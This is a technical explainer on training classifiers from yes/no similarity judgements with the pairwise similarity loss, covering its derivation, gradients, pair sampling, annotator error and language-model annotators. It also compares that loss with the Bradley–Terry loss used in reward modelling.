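# Learning from yes/no similarity judgements: the pairwise logistic loss and its relation to reward modelling

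## What a similarity judgement is and what the loss does with it

A similarity judgement is a person's yes/no answer to whether two items belong together. For example, an annotator looks at two photographs and clicks "yes" if they seem to show the same kind of thing. The annotator isn't told what the kinds are and never names one. A few thousand such answers can be enough to train a classifier, here a neural network that sorts each photograph into one of several groups. Training uses the pairwise similarity loss, a formula that gives a number for how badly the network's current sorting fits each answer.

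For *Deep Clustering with Incomplete Noisy Pairwise Annotations*, Nguyen, Ibrahim and Fu (2023) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to say whether the two photographs in each of 8,994 pairs were similar. The photographs came from a set of 10,000 in ten categories. A set that size has about 50 million possible pairs, so the workers judged roughly one in 5,600. The researchers checked the answers by hand and found that 23.09% were wrong.

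Hsu, Lv and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-class Classification without Multi-class Labels*, point out that category labels are expensive and that somebody has to know all the categories beforehand. Non-experts may also find it easier to say whether two examples belong to the same category than to name the category. Someone who has never heard the word "spaniel" can still see that two photographs show the same sort of dog.

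Preference comparisons are a better-known way of learning from human judgements about pairs. An annotator reads two replies from a chatbot and picks the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a network that gives each output a score, usually with the Bradley–Terry loss. Both this loss and the pairwise logistic loss for similarity judgements are sometimes called "logistic", but they differ, as a small numerical example shows.

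### From two photographs to one probability

For each photograph, the network produces a membership vector of K probabilities, one for each group the photograph could belong to, which sum to 1. If K = 3 and the vector for photograph A is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the network gives A a 70% chance of belonging to group 1. The numbering of the groups is arbitrary.

A network's last layer produces logits, raw outputs that can be any real number. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1 by raising e to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the total. For example, logits of 1.95, 0.69 and 0 become about 7, 2 and 1, and dividing by their total of 10 gives A's vector of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

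Photograph B has the vector (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). If we draw one group label for A at random using A's probabilities, and independently draw one for B using B's, both labels are group 1 with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. They are both group 2 with probability 0.06 and both group 3 with probability 0.01. The total, 0.49, is the inner product of the two vectors (multiply them entry by entry and add up), and the loss uses it as the probability that the annotator says "yes". A third photograph, C, has the vector (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), and its inner product with A is only 0.17.

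The inner product depends on how confident the network is as well as on how alike the two vectors are. A second photograph with exactly A's vector would have an inner product with A of 0.54, barely more than B's 0.49. The value reaches 1 only when both vectors have all their weight on the same group.

The same formula can be interpreted in two ways. In the model of Hsu and colleagues, every photograph has one true class, and a spread-out vector means the network is uncertain which. Nguyen and colleagues also allow an item to belong partly to several groups, as a news story might be about both sport and money. They treat the annotator's answer as random, with the probability of "yes" equal to the inner product. On this interpretation, even a perfect network would give some pairs a probability near 0.5, and two careful annotators could disagree about those pairs without either making a mistake.

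### Each loss in one line

The likelihood of a set of answers is the probability that the model assigns to them. Suppose the annotator said "yes" to A and B and "no" to A and C. The model gave those answers probabilities of 0.49 and 1 − 0.17 = 0.83, so the likelihood is their product, about 0.41. With thousands of answers the product becomes too small to work with, so researchers take its natural logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and flip the sign so that lower is better. The result is called the log loss. Here the "yes" adds −log 0.49 = 0.71 to the loss and the "no" adds −log 0.83 = 0.19. If the annotator had said "yes" to A and C, that answer would have added 1.77. The loss grows without limit as the probability the model assigns to the annotator's answer approaches zero.

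Write *m* for a membership vector, and let *y* be 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The pairwise similarity loss is

$$L_{\text{sim}} = -\sum_{(i,j)} \Big[\, y_{ij}\log\big(m_i^\top m_j\big) + (1-y_{ij})\log\big(1-m_i^\top m_j\big) \Big].$$

For any one pair only one of the two terms counts, because *y* or 1 − *y* is zero.

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the summed loss. Suppose the vectors for A and B both move to (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). Their inner product rises to about 0.82, and the loss for the "yes" falls from 0.71 to 0.20. The loss for a "no" is smallest when the two vectors overlap as little as possible. Reducing both kinds of loss leads the network to produce confident vectors that put similar photographs in the same group, as a classifier trained on named categories does. The network cannot learn the groups' names from the answers, because swapping groups 1 and 3 in every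 vector changes no inner product. When names are needed, Hsu and colleagues assign them afterwards by checking which group some photographs of known class fall into.

The Bradley–Terry loss needs one more ingredient, the logistic function

$$\sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. It takes 0 to 0.5, 2 to 0.88 and −2 to 0.12. Run backwards, it takes a probability to its log-odds, the other common meaning of "logit". If a reward model scores one reply at 3 and another at 1, the difference is 2, and the predicted probability that the annotator prefers the first reply is 0.88. If the annotator does prefer it, the log loss is 0.13. If not, it is 2.13. With *r* for a score, *w* for the reply that won and *l* for the one that lost, the whole loss is

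$$L_{\text{BT}} = -\sum_{(w,l)} \log \sigma\big(r_w - r_l\big).$$

### Two meanings of "logistic loss"

Nguyen and colleagues call the pairwise similarity loss a logistic loss and describe it as an extension of logistic regression, but the logistic function does not appear in its formula.

"Logistic loss" has two meanings. In the looser sense, it is any log loss on a yes/no outcome, wherever the probability came from, so the similarity loss qualifies. In the stricter sense, the model produces a score that can be any real number, the logistic function turns the score into a probability, and the log loss is applied to that probability. Bradley–Terry fits the stricter sense exactly, and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences.

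The similarity loss does not need the logistic function, because the inner product of two membership vectors is already a probability. The inner product lies between 0 and 1, so applying the logistic function would map it to a value between 0.5 and 0.73. The model could then never predict that "no" is more likely than "yes", and even a perfectly separated "no" pair would have a loss of 0.69. This mistake is easy to make in code because libraries commonly offer two versions of the yes/no log loss, one that expects a probability and one that expects a logit.

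The softmax, which comes one step earlier, is closely related to the logistic function. With only two groups, it is the logistic function of the difference between the two logits. Bradley–Terry can also be written as a softmax, but over the scores of the two replies rather than over the groups for a single item.

Hsu and colleagues call the similarity loss the Meta Classification Likelihood. They note that it has the form of a binary cross-entropy, which is another term for log loss on a yes/no outcome.

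### Where the two losses come from

The similarity loss grew out of constrained clustering. Clustering algorithms group data without labels, and Wagstaff and Cardie (2000), in *Clustering with Instance-level Constraints*, proposed adding constraints on pairs of items. A must-link constraint forces two items into the same cluster, and a cannot-link constraint keeps them apart. On a data set of 47 soybean plants, covering four diseases, 100 randomly chosen constraints raised the share of correctly grouped pairs from 84.9% to 95.7%, counting only pairs that the constraints did not already settle. Gains were clear on three of the four data sets tested and very small on the fourth, which contained tic-tac-toe positions. Constraints can also be collected without asking a person. Kuncheva, Williams and Hennessey (2022), in *A Bibliographic View on Constrained Clustering*, give the example of telling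 individual animals apart in a video. Two animals in the same frame must be different, and tracking software can link sightings of one animal across frames.

Neural versions appeared in the mid-2010s. Hsu and Kira (2015), in *Neural network-based clustering using pairwise constraints*, treated a network's softmax output as a distribution over clusters and trained the network on similar and dissimilar pairs. Their loss used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, to pull similar pairs together and push dissimilar pairs apart; the inner-product loss came later. Hsu, Lv and Kira (2017), in *Learning to cluster in order to transfer across domains and tasks*, replaced the human answers with predictions from a network trained to recognise similarity on other categories, and used those predictions to cluster categories the network had never seen.

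The inner-product loss followed in 2019, and it mattered most in deep networks. Hsu and colleagues trained a 16-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The error rate was 7.6% with named classes, 8.3% with the inner-product loss and 81.1% with the older divergence loss. They suspect that the older loss gets stuck because the divergence between two identical distributions is zero whatever those distributions are. If a network spreads both photographs evenly over ten groups, the divergence loss for a "yes" is zero. The inner product is 0.1, which gives a loss of 2.3 that training can still reduce. However, they computed their yes/no answers from existing class labels, so the 8.3% is a result for accurate and plentiful answers. It doesn't show how well the loss works when workers get 23% of pairs wrong. *A Framework for Deep Constrained Clustering* (Zhang,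 Zhan and colleagues, 2021) uses the same expression in the vocabulary of 2000, with one term for must-link pairs and another for cannot-link pairs.

The Bradley–Terry model is much older. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) recounts that Ernst Zermelo set out the model in 1928 to rate chess players, and that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. In its original form, each player has a positive strength, and a player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 1 with probability 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. Using the logarithms of the strengths as scores gives the version in which the probability of winning depends on the difference between the two players' scores.

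*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the Bradley–Terry model to training neural networks by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. Contractors watched pairs of clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, usually within three to five seconds. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices and trained the system to score well on it. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour with no obvious reward formula. The approach later spread to language models, and *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes Bradley–Terry as the default objective for reward modelling from pairwise preferences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it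 the most common basis for such models, but warns that preference data are not ground truth, because two reasonable annotators may disagree and some annotators favour a confident answer even when it is wrong.

### The work in order

Training a classifier from similarity judgements starts with choosing the question, because "Do these belong together?" can mean many things. With 50 million possible pairs, somebody must also decide which few thousand to ask about. The next step is to write the loss in code and train with it. A low loss doesn't guarantee the right groups, so the step after that is to check whether the answers are enough to determine the groups at all.

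People who already train reward models will want to know how the similarity loss compares with the one they use, and whether yes/no answers about similarity could help a reward model directly. Real annotators make mistakes, and they may also disagree about what counts as the same, which answering more carefully won't fix. The trained model also needs to be checked against something other than the answers it learned from before anyone can judge how far the published evidence supports using the method.

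## Choosing the question and the pairs to label

A yes/no question about two items is the simplest way to collect similarity judgements, but an annotator can also compare three items or sort a handful into piles. The question format and the choice of which items to show together both affect how many training pairs you can get for a given budget and how many of those pairs are mislabelled.

### Three ways to ask

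Each yes/no question produces one training pair, which the pairwise similarity loss can use directly. The annotator has to decide how alike two items must be to count as similar.

An odd-one-out question avoids that decision by showing three items and asking which two are most alike. If the annotator picks A and B, they are more alike than either is to C, but they may still belong to different groups. With ten equal groups, three random items come from three different groups 72% of the time (0.9 × 0.8), and the annotator still has to pick a pair. Turning every picked pair into a "yes" would therefore give a wrong label most of the time. Using these answers requires a method built for relative comparisons. *Crowdsourced correlation clustering with relative distance comparisons* (Ukkonen, 2017) presents one that groups items directly from statements of the form "A is closer to B than to C".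 Researchers have also used three-way questions about robot trajectories in reward modelling.

In a sorting task, the annotator sorts a set of items into as many piles as seem right. Any two items in the same pile become a "yes" pair, and any two in different piles become a "no" pair, so sorting eight items yields 28 training pairs. The set has to be small because the annotator must keep all of it in mind. In *Clustering Without Knowing How To* (2022), crowd workers grouped items by style, in a format borrowed from an earlier crowdclustering study. Three to eight items per task worked best. With larger sets, workers made mistakes such as putting similar items in different piles.

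Comparing every pair among 1,000 items would take about 500,000 questions. *Clustering Without Knowing How To* instead samples items so that each appears log₂N × log_M N times, where N is the number of items and M the number per task. For 1,000 items and eight per task, each item would appear about 33 times, which takes roughly 4,100 tasks. Three workers did each task, so the total would be about 12,400 answers.

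The smallest useful sorting task has three items. *Tensor-Based Crowdsourced Clustering via Triangle Queries* (Korlakai Vinayak, Zrnic and Hassibi) lists its five possible answers: all three match, only one of the three pairs matches, or nothing matches. Three separate yes/no questions would allow eight combinations of answers, but three of those are contradictory, because if A matches B and B matches C, then A must match C. *Crowdsourced Clustering* (2016) compared random triples with random pairs on Amazon Mechanical Turk. For the same total response time, triples gave many more pair labels, and more reliable ones.

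*A Worker-Task Specialization Model for Crowdsourcing* (2021) is more cautious, noting that people make more errors on complex questions and leaving open whether such questions save money in practice. However, its main example is a question about a logical combination of several labels, and answering that is less natural than sorting photographs.

The labels from one sorting task are also not independent. Putting one of eight photographs in the wrong pile can mislabel up to seven pairs at once, so 28 labels from one sort give less information than 28 separate answers. Wilber, Kwak and Belongie (2014), in *Cost-Effective HITs for Relative Similarity Comparisons*, measured a similar trade-off. Their workers looked at a photograph of food and picked, for example, the four of 16 others that would taste most like it, which gives 4 × 12 = 48 relative comparisons per screen. Each comparison was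 less informative than one asked separately, but the lower price more than made up for the difference. They collected 189,519 distinct comparisons for $158.30, whereas asking for them one at a time would have cost about $2,628.

### The threshold problem

The main objection to yes/no questions is that "similar" has no fixed cut-off, so each annotator has to choose their own. One may say "yes" to a spaniel and a poodle because both are dogs, and another may say "no" because the breeds differ. *VICE* (2022) raises this problem for similarity ratings, which people calibrate differently. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) gives it as a reason to prefer odd-one-out questions, which don't require everyone to interpret a scale the same way.

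Private thresholds matter even when a question has a right answer. In *Contributions of face processing, social anhedonia and mentalizing*, people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. They were right about 82.9% of the pairs of different people but only 64.8% of the pairs of the same person. Those who did better on one kind of pair tended to do worse on the other (the correlation was −0.53, and −0.49 in a second, large data set). If people differed only in skill, the best would do well on both kinds, so the negative correlation suggests that they also differ in how readily they say "same". *Face identification proficiency test designed using item response theory* adds that people's answers can shift depending on how bad they think the consequences of each kind of mistake would be. An annotator who expects a penalty for a wrong "yes" will probably say "no" more often.

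Stating a criterion in the question can leave labellers less room to set their own thresholds. "Do these two dogs belong to the same breed?", the question in AIhub's *crowdsourced clustering via active querying* (2024), leaves much less room than "Are these similar?" In *Feature instructions improve face-matching accuracy*, 32 people matched faces before and after being told which facial features to compare. Their sensitivity, which is how well they told matching pairs from non-matching ones whatever their threshold, rose from 2.09 to 3.30 for photographs taken on the same day. It rose from 1.88 to 2.51 for photographs taken on different days, but that gain wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Instructions can evidently help people look at the right things, but a rise in sensitivity isn't direct evidence that their thresholds moved closer together.

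Examples can also convey the criterion. In *Interactive Deep Clustering via Value Mining*, Liu, Hu and colleagues show the annotator one photograph beside five others, each representing a different nearby cluster, and ask which one matches, if any. They argue that people understand the differences between groups better this way than when asked about only two photographs. If the five clusters really are different groups, a match gives one "yes" pair and four "no" pairs, and rejecting all five gives five "no" pairs.

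Odd-one-out questions remove the threshold, but people still disagree on the answers. For the object photographs in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, the best possible predictor would match people's choices only about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The answers also don't determine how coarse the groups should be, which a classifier needs. If someone always pairs the spaniel with the poodle and never with the cat, we still can't tell whether the two dogs belong in one group or two. A written criterion settles this, so yes/no questions or small sorting tasks with a clear criterion suit the pairwise similarity loss better.

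### How many random pairs match

With K groups of equal size, two items picked at random belong to the same group with probability 1/K. Ten thousand random pairs over ten groups therefore give about 1,000 "yes" answers and 9,000 "no" answers. With 77 groups, they give only about 130 "yes" answers. If the groups are unequal, the chance of a match is the sum of the squares of their shares. A group with 1% of the items supplies a matching pair only once in 10,000 draws on average.

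This is wasteful because a "yes" is more informative than a "no". If the first item's group is known, a "yes" cuts the second item's possible groups from ten to one, while a "no" cuts them only from ten to nine. A "yes" therefore gives 3.3 bits of information and a "no" gives 0.15. Random pairs average 0.47 bits per question, compared with 1 bit if half the answers were "yes".

When matches are rare, a "yes" is also more likely to be wrong. Suppose annotators mislabel 5% of matching pairs and 5% of non-matching pairs. Of the 10,000 answers, 950 are correct "yes" answers and 450 are wrong ones, so about a third of the "yes" answers are wrong. Of the 8,600 "no" answers, only 50 are wrong.

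Researchers can over-sample likely matches instead. They usually use a pretrained network to turn each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar items, and then ask about pairs whose embeddings are close. If half of those pairs match, 10,000 questions give 5,000 matching pairs, and at the same 5% error rate only 5% of the "yes" answers would be wrong. In practice the error rate would probably rise, because near neighbours that don't match are hard to tell apart.

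Over-sampling distorts the base rate, the share of all pairs that match. If half the sampled answers are "yes", ten equal groups can look like two. Whether over-sampling also distorts the trained model's probabilities depends on how the researchers chose the pairs. Choosing them by embedding doesn't change the right answer for any pair, so the loss can still fit each pair's probability. But a network trained only on near neighbours may fail to keep distant groups apart, because its training data includes no pairs from those groups. Adding some random pairs would supply them.

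Choosing pairs by their answers is worse. If a team keeps every "yes" but throws away eight of every nine "no" answers to balance the data, it multiplies the odds of "yes" by nine for every kind of pair. Two photographs with a true "yes" probability of 0.49 would then appear to have a probability of about 0.90. Giving each remaining "no" nine times the weight in the loss corrects this, provided the team recorded what it threw away.

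### How far a few answers reach

Similarity judgements can be used to infer labels for other pairs because belonging to the same group is transitive. If A belongs with B, and B with C, then A belongs with C. If A belongs with B but B doesn't belong with C, then A doesn't belong with C. When there are more than two groups, two "no" answers don't determine the label of the third pair. For 100 photographs in the same group, 99 "yes" answers are enough to label all 4,950 pairs if the 99 pairs connect all the photographs.

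Lahouti, Kostina and Hassibi (2021), in *How to Query An Oracle?*, calculate that comparing each item with one representative of each group takes about K/2 questions per item when there are K equally likely groups. For 10,000 photographs in ten groups, that is about 50,000 questions, compared with about 50 million for comparing every pair. Their own scheme asks about k items at once and reduces the number of questions per item to the order of K/k². Comparing items with representatives groups every item correctly only if all the answers are right.

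The pairwise similarity loss has a similar effect, without deriving these implications explicitly. If the inner products of A with B and of B with C are both close to 1, all three membership vectors must have most of their weight on the same group, so the inner product of A with C is also close to 1.

Chains like this form only if the pairs overlap. Ten thousand questions about 20,000 different photographs would compare each photograph with only one other. In the Mechanical Turk data of Nguyen and colleagues, each photograph appears in about 1.8 pairs on average. If those pairs were drawn at random from ten equal groups, each photograph would have about 0.18 true matches among them, and random links don't form long chains until items average more than one link each. The answers barely connect the photographs, so the network has to generalise from what they look like. AIhub describes a related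 limit on methods that group items using only the answers to random pairs. Such methods can recover only groups whose size is at least on the order of the square root of the number of items, which is around 100 for 10,000 items.

The same chains also spread mistakes, so one wrong "yes" between two groups of 100 implies 10,000 false matches. Gribel, Gendreau and Vidal (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Clustering with Inaccurate Pairwise Annotations*, describe an older method that merges all must-linked items before clustering, and warn that wrong links can strongly affect its results. A wrong "yes" does less harm with the similarity loss because it adds only one term to the sum, and correct answers can outweigh it. That protection disappears if researchers infer all the implied pairs and train on them as if people had labelled each one.

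### Choosing pairs actively

In active selection, the answers so far help decide what to ask next. Xiong, Johnson and Corso (2014), in *Active Clustering with Model-Based Uncertainty Reduction*, argue that random pairs are often redundant, and cite evidence that badly chosen constraints can make clustering worse than having none. Their method picks the single item that should reduce the overall uncertainty most, rather than a pair, because an answer about two uncertain items gives little information about any others. It then compares that item with the groups already settled until it finds a match. If the item matches none, it starts a new group, so the method doesn't need the number of groups in advance. For the same number of questions, the method did better than earlier ones on data that included photographs of faces, leaves and dogs.

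Uncertainty alone can be a poor guide, since the most uncertain items may be outliers. Liu and colleagues therefore also favoured items with many close neighbours, where one answer could correct several assignments. They found that these two criteria still selected most items from a few clusters, so they added a third that favours items unlike those already chosen. They asked about 500 of the 13,000 to 60,000 items in each data set.

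*Almost Asymptotically Optimal Active Clustering Through Pairwise Observations* (2026) treats the choice of pair as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options and sees a noisy result each time. Here, each option is a pair and each result is an answer about that pair. The aim is to bring the chance of a wrong clustering below a set target.

Active selection has a drawback when annotators make mistakes, because the most useful questions tend to concern items near the border between groups, which are also the easiest to get wrong. Recent work with language models has measured how much this matters.

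### Language models as annotators

A language model can answer similarity questions about texts far more cheaply than people can, but its "yes" answers need checking. In *Optimized Algorithms for Text Clustering with LLM-Generated Constraints*, Jia, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a model sort small sets of texts into groups. One test used Banking77, a collection of bank customers' questions in 77 categories. When constraints covered 2% of the texts, sorting took 91 queries to produce the must-links (pairs judged to belong together), and 96% of these were correct according to the true categories. An earlier method that asked about one pair at a time took 5,260 queries, and 10% of its must-links were correct. Across three data sets, 86–100% of must-links were correct with sorting, compared with 8–84% with the earlier method.

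Other differences between the methods confound this comparison of sorting with yes/no questions. The earlier method got many of its must-links indirectly, from steps meant to find cannot-links, and Jia and colleagues chose sets of texts that were already close together. Both methods scored above 99% on cannot-links, but with 77 groups of equal size, answering "no" to every random pair would score 98.7%.

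Nie, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Group-Penalty k-means for Text Clustering with Noisy LLM-Generated Constraints*, tested nine text data sets with 10 to 150 groups. They picked texts near the centres of rough initial clusters and asked a model whether each text's nearest neighbours matched it. The resulting must-links were 88.9% correct. The cannot-links, which came from a separate procedure for texts far apart, were 97.8% correct. On the same data, Jia and colleagues' method produced must-links that were only 72.6% correct. The 72.6% is a share of pairs, so one large set that wrongly mixes groups lowers it a lot.

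Overall, about 4% of the model's links in Nie and colleagues' study were wrong, compared with 23% of the human answers that Nguyen and colleagues collected. These error rates are hard to compare because the human answers were about photographs, while most of the model's links were easy "no" answers about distant texts. Adding the links raised average clustering accuracy from 53.1% to 58.8%. That result used a version of k-means, which assigns each item to the nearest cluster centre, so the gain may not carry over to a network trained with the similarity loss.

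The results were much worse when Nie and colleagues used active selection to pick 2,560 pairs per data set, favouring texts near the borders between clusters. Only 42–58% of the model's must-links were correct, depending on the setup. When the answers came from the true labels, active selection raised accuracy from 58.5% to as much as 59.8%. With the model's answers, accuracy reached at most 58.9%, compared with 58.8% without active selection. Wrong links also merged separate groups. In one setup, about 650 correct must-links formed 51 groups on average, while the model's 930 or so formed only eight.

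The model runs in that experiment used 13.8 million tokens, the word fragments by which providers measure usage. An earlier version of the request listed the texts in a separate table and referred to them by number, and the model got only 8 of 32 test pairs right. When both texts were included directly in each question, it got all 32 right. The faulty version had used another 10.4 million tokens on top of the 13.8 million.

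## Writing the loss and training with it

The pairwise similarity loss follows from a short probability argument with one approximate step. Hsu and colleagues assume that every photograph has one true but hidden group. The network's membership vector gives the probability it assigns to each possible group. They also assume that the annotator never makes a mistake, answering "yes" if two photographs share a group and "no" otherwise.

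### Deriving the loss

To compute the likelihood of a whole set of answers under this model, you would list every way of assigning groups to the photographs, keep the assignments that agree with all the answers, and add up their probabilities. Three photographs and three groups allow only 27 assignments, but ten thousand photographs and ten groups allow 10 to the power of 10,000, which is too many to list. The sum also doesn't split into smaller independent sums, because each answer links two photographs and other answers link those two to more.

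Hsu and colleagues therefore assume that, given the two photographs, the answer about them is independent of all the other answers. The likelihood then becomes a product with one factor per pair. The factor for a "yes" covers the cases where both photographs are in group 1, both are in group 2, and so on:

$$p_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} m_{ik}\,m_{jk}.$$

A "no" covers every other case, so its factor is 1 − *p*. The pairwise similarity loss is the negative logarithm of the product.

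The independence assumption ignores the logical links between answers. For the three photographs from earlier, with vectors A = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), B = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and C = (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), the exact probability that all three belong to the same group is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.1 plus the matching terms for groups 2 and 3, or 0.056. The product of the three pair probabilities is only 0.49 × 0.17 × 0.17 = 0.014. The product also gives a probability of 0.069 to an impossible combination, in which A matches B and B matches C but A doesn't match C.

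Treating the answers as independent does little harm when they are correct. Hsu and colleagues argue that misclassifying a photograph contradicts some of the answers under both the exact and the simplified likelihood, so the two have the same best solution. They accept that fitting the answers jointly might do better when some are wrong and the answers depend on each other.

The exact likelihood, however, gives contradictory answers a probability of zero, so a single inconsistent triangle makes the loss infinite whatever the network does. *Revisiting Probabilistic Models for Clustering with Pair-Wise Constraints* found that a model which strictly enforces every constraint gave poor results when even a small number were wrong. Treating the answers as independent is therefore probably an advantage when they come from real people. In the model of Nguyen and colleagues, each answer is a separate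 random draw, so assuming independence loses nothing.

### What one answer does to an item

Training changes the network by following the gradient, which measures how fast the loss rises as each number in the network increases. An answer's effect is easiest to see in the gradient on the logits that go into the softmax.

Write *z* for the logits of item *i*, and drop the subscripts on *p*. Raising the logit for group *k* raises the item's membership in that group and lowers the others, and the net effect on *p* is

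$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial z_{ik}} = m_{ik}\,(m_{jk} - p).$$

The loss is −log *p* for a "yes" and −log(1 − *p*) for a "no". Applying the chain rule and rearranging gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{ik}} = m_{ik} - \frac{m_{ik}\,m_{jk}}{p} \ \ \text{(yes)}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{ik}} = m_{ik} - \frac{m_{ik}\,(1-m_{jk})}{1-p} \ \ \text{(no)}.$$

In both cases the gradient is item *i*'s current membership vector minus a second membership vector. The second vector is the one Bayes' rule gives for item *i* once you know the answer, assuming the network's two vectors were right beforehand.

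For A and B, *p* is 0.49. After a "yes", A's updated membership in group 1 is 0.42/0.49 = 0.857, and the other two entries are 0.122 and 0.020. The gradient on A's logits is therefore (−0.157, 0.078, 0.080). Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the first logit and lowers the other two. One step moves A only a small part of the way to the updated membership, depending on the learning rate. The table shows where each answer would move A.

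| Answer about A | Probability the model gave it | Vector that A moves towards |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" with B | 0.49 | (0.857, 0.122, 0.020) |
| "No" with B | 0.51 | (0.549, 0.275, 0.176) |
| "Yes" with C | 0.17 | (0.412, 0.118, 0.471) |
| "No" with C | 0.83 | (0.759, 0.217, 0.024) |

A "no" with C is expected and barely changes A, while a "yes" would be surprising and would move almost half of A's membership to group 3. After a "yes", A and its partner move towards the same vector because they must share a group.

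Ordinary training with class labels has a gradient of the same form. If someone had labelled A as group 1, the gradient would be A's current membership minus (1, 0, 0). A similarity judgement works like a class label inferred partly from the network's current prediction for the other item. If that prediction is wrong, the judgement moves A's membership in the wrong direction, and only other pairs can correct the error.

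The formula also limits how much one answer can contribute to the gradient. Each entry is a difference between two probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1, even though the loss has no upper limit.

### Starting from nothing

Suppose the network spreads every item evenly over all K groups. Then *p* is 1/K for every pair, and the updated membership is 1/K in every group whether the answer is "yes" or "no". The gradient is exactly zero, so training on any number of answers would not change the network.

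With ten groups, the loss for a "yes" at this uniform point is 2.3. The point is a saddle, where the loss surface is flat but some directions lead down, so training can reduce the loss only because real networks never start exactly there. Random initial weights give each item slightly uneven memberships. If A is spread evenly over the ten groups and B has 0.12 on group 1 instead of 0.10, a "yes" moves A's membership in group 1 towards 0.12, and a "no" moves it towards 0.098. These small changes add up over many pairs, and the groups start to separate.

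The same numbers show a risk in over-sampling matches. Near the uniform point, a "yes" pulls nine times as hard as a "no" pushes (0.020 against 0.0022). Random pairs from ten equal groups contain nine "no" answers for each "yes", so the two forces cancel if all the items happen to lean towards group 1. If half the answers are "yes", the pull is much stronger, and early in training all the items can drift together into whichever group is slightly ahead. The "no" answers eventually push them apart, because their loss grows steeply as *p* approaches 1. With only "yes" answers, nothing stops the drift, and putting every item in one group would fit the data perfectly.

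The strong effect of a "yes" here comes from the logarithm. *A Classification-Based Approach to Semi-Supervised Clustering with Pairwise Constraints* (Śmieja, Struski and Figueiredo, 2020) uses the same probability *p* but a linear loss of 1 − *p* for a "yes" and *p* for a "no". This multiplies the "yes" gradient by *p* and the "no" gradient by 1 − *p*, so near the uniform point the two gradients are equally large.

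With the linear loss, "no" answers mostly control the sizes of the groups. Śmieja and colleagues show that when nearly all pairs are "no", the average loss is roughly the sum of the squared group shares. With three groups, shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give 0.38, and equal shares give the minimum of 0.33. They conclude that "yes" answers mostly determine which items go together, and that a wrong "yes" does more damage than a wrong "no".

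The linear loss also has a much smaller gradient than the logarithmic loss when a label contradicts a confident prediction. If the network gives a pair a *p* of 0.01 and the annotator says "yes", the linear gradient is a hundredth of the logarithmic one. This offers some protection against annotator errors, but it slows learning when the network is wrong.

### Soft membership means doubt

Any annotator would say "yes" when comparing an item with an exact copy of itself, but for A, as the first section showed, *p* is only 0.54. The "yes" therefore gives a loss of 0.62, and training on it moves A's probabilities towards (0.907, 0.074, 0.019). Repeating the comparison would keep pushing A's probability of group 1 towards 1, even though the answer carries no information about which group A belongs to.

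The loss treats a spread-out vector as doubt about a single true group, which causes problems when items really are mixtures. Suppose two films are each half comedy and half horror, with vectors of (0.5, 0.5). People would probably say they belong together, but the model gives that answer a probability of only 0.5. It can make "yes" nearly certain only by putting both films entirely in the same genre. Other answers may conflict with that assignment, for example if people also match these films with pure comedies and pure horror films, and training would then produce a compromise.

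So membership vectors trained this way can't be used to measure graded likeness, meaning how closely two items' mixtures agree. An inner product of 0.5 could come from two identical mixtures, or from a pure comedy and an even mixture.

### The training procedure

Each training step takes a batch of items, runs the network on them and adds up the loss over the pairs in the batch. Hsu and colleagues used batches of 100 photographs. The network processes each photograph once, and computing the loss over all 4,950 pairs then takes almost no extra computation. For a data set with 100 classes, they used batches of 1,000, which contain about 5,000 matching pairs if the classes are equal in size, compared with about 50 in a batch of 100.

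This works when the answer for every pair is known, but with human answers, most pairs in a random batch have none. In the Mechanical Turk data of Nguyen and colleagues, a random batch of 100 photographs would contain about 0.9 answered pairs on average. It is better to draw the answered pairs, say 100 at a time, and run the network on the photographs in them.

Rounding can also break training. If both photographs in a "no" pair have almost all their weight on the same group, *p* can be 0.99999999, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly 1. Computing the loss then means taking the logarithm of zero. The usual remedy is to clamp *p* between, for example, 0.000001 and 0.999999, so that no single answer can add more than 13.8 to the loss.

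Outside the permitted range the clamped value is constant, so its gradient is zero and the pairs that the network gets most confidently wrong stop contributing to training. A more careful implementation computes log *p* from the logarithms of the memberships, and finds 1 − *p* by adding up the probabilities of the mismatched combinations of groups instead of subtracting *p* from 1. Both calculations stay accurate for extreme values, so these pairs keep a nonzero gradient.

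#### Pretrained features

A few thousand answers are too few to train an image network from scratch, so most researchers start from one that has already learned useful features from unlabelled data. In *ConstraintMatch for Semi-constrained Clustering*, Goschenhofer, Bischl and Kira (2023) started with a network that had learned to group photographs without any answers, then trained it with this loss. On the ten classes of CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 87.6% to 90.1% with 5,000 pairs and to 90.9% with 10,000. Training on all the pairs gave 94.9%.

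On harder data sets, training on the same number of pairs fell much further short of training on all of them. On photographs in 20 broad classes, 10,000 pairs raised accuracy from 45.9% to 52.5%, while all the pairs gave 78.0%. On photographs of dog breeds, 10,000 pairs lowered accuracy from 47.2% to 45.5%, while all the pairs gave 67.1%. Goschenhofer and colleagues suspect overfitting in the 20-class case, since 10,000 random pairs contain only about 500 "yes" answers, which the network can quickly memorise.

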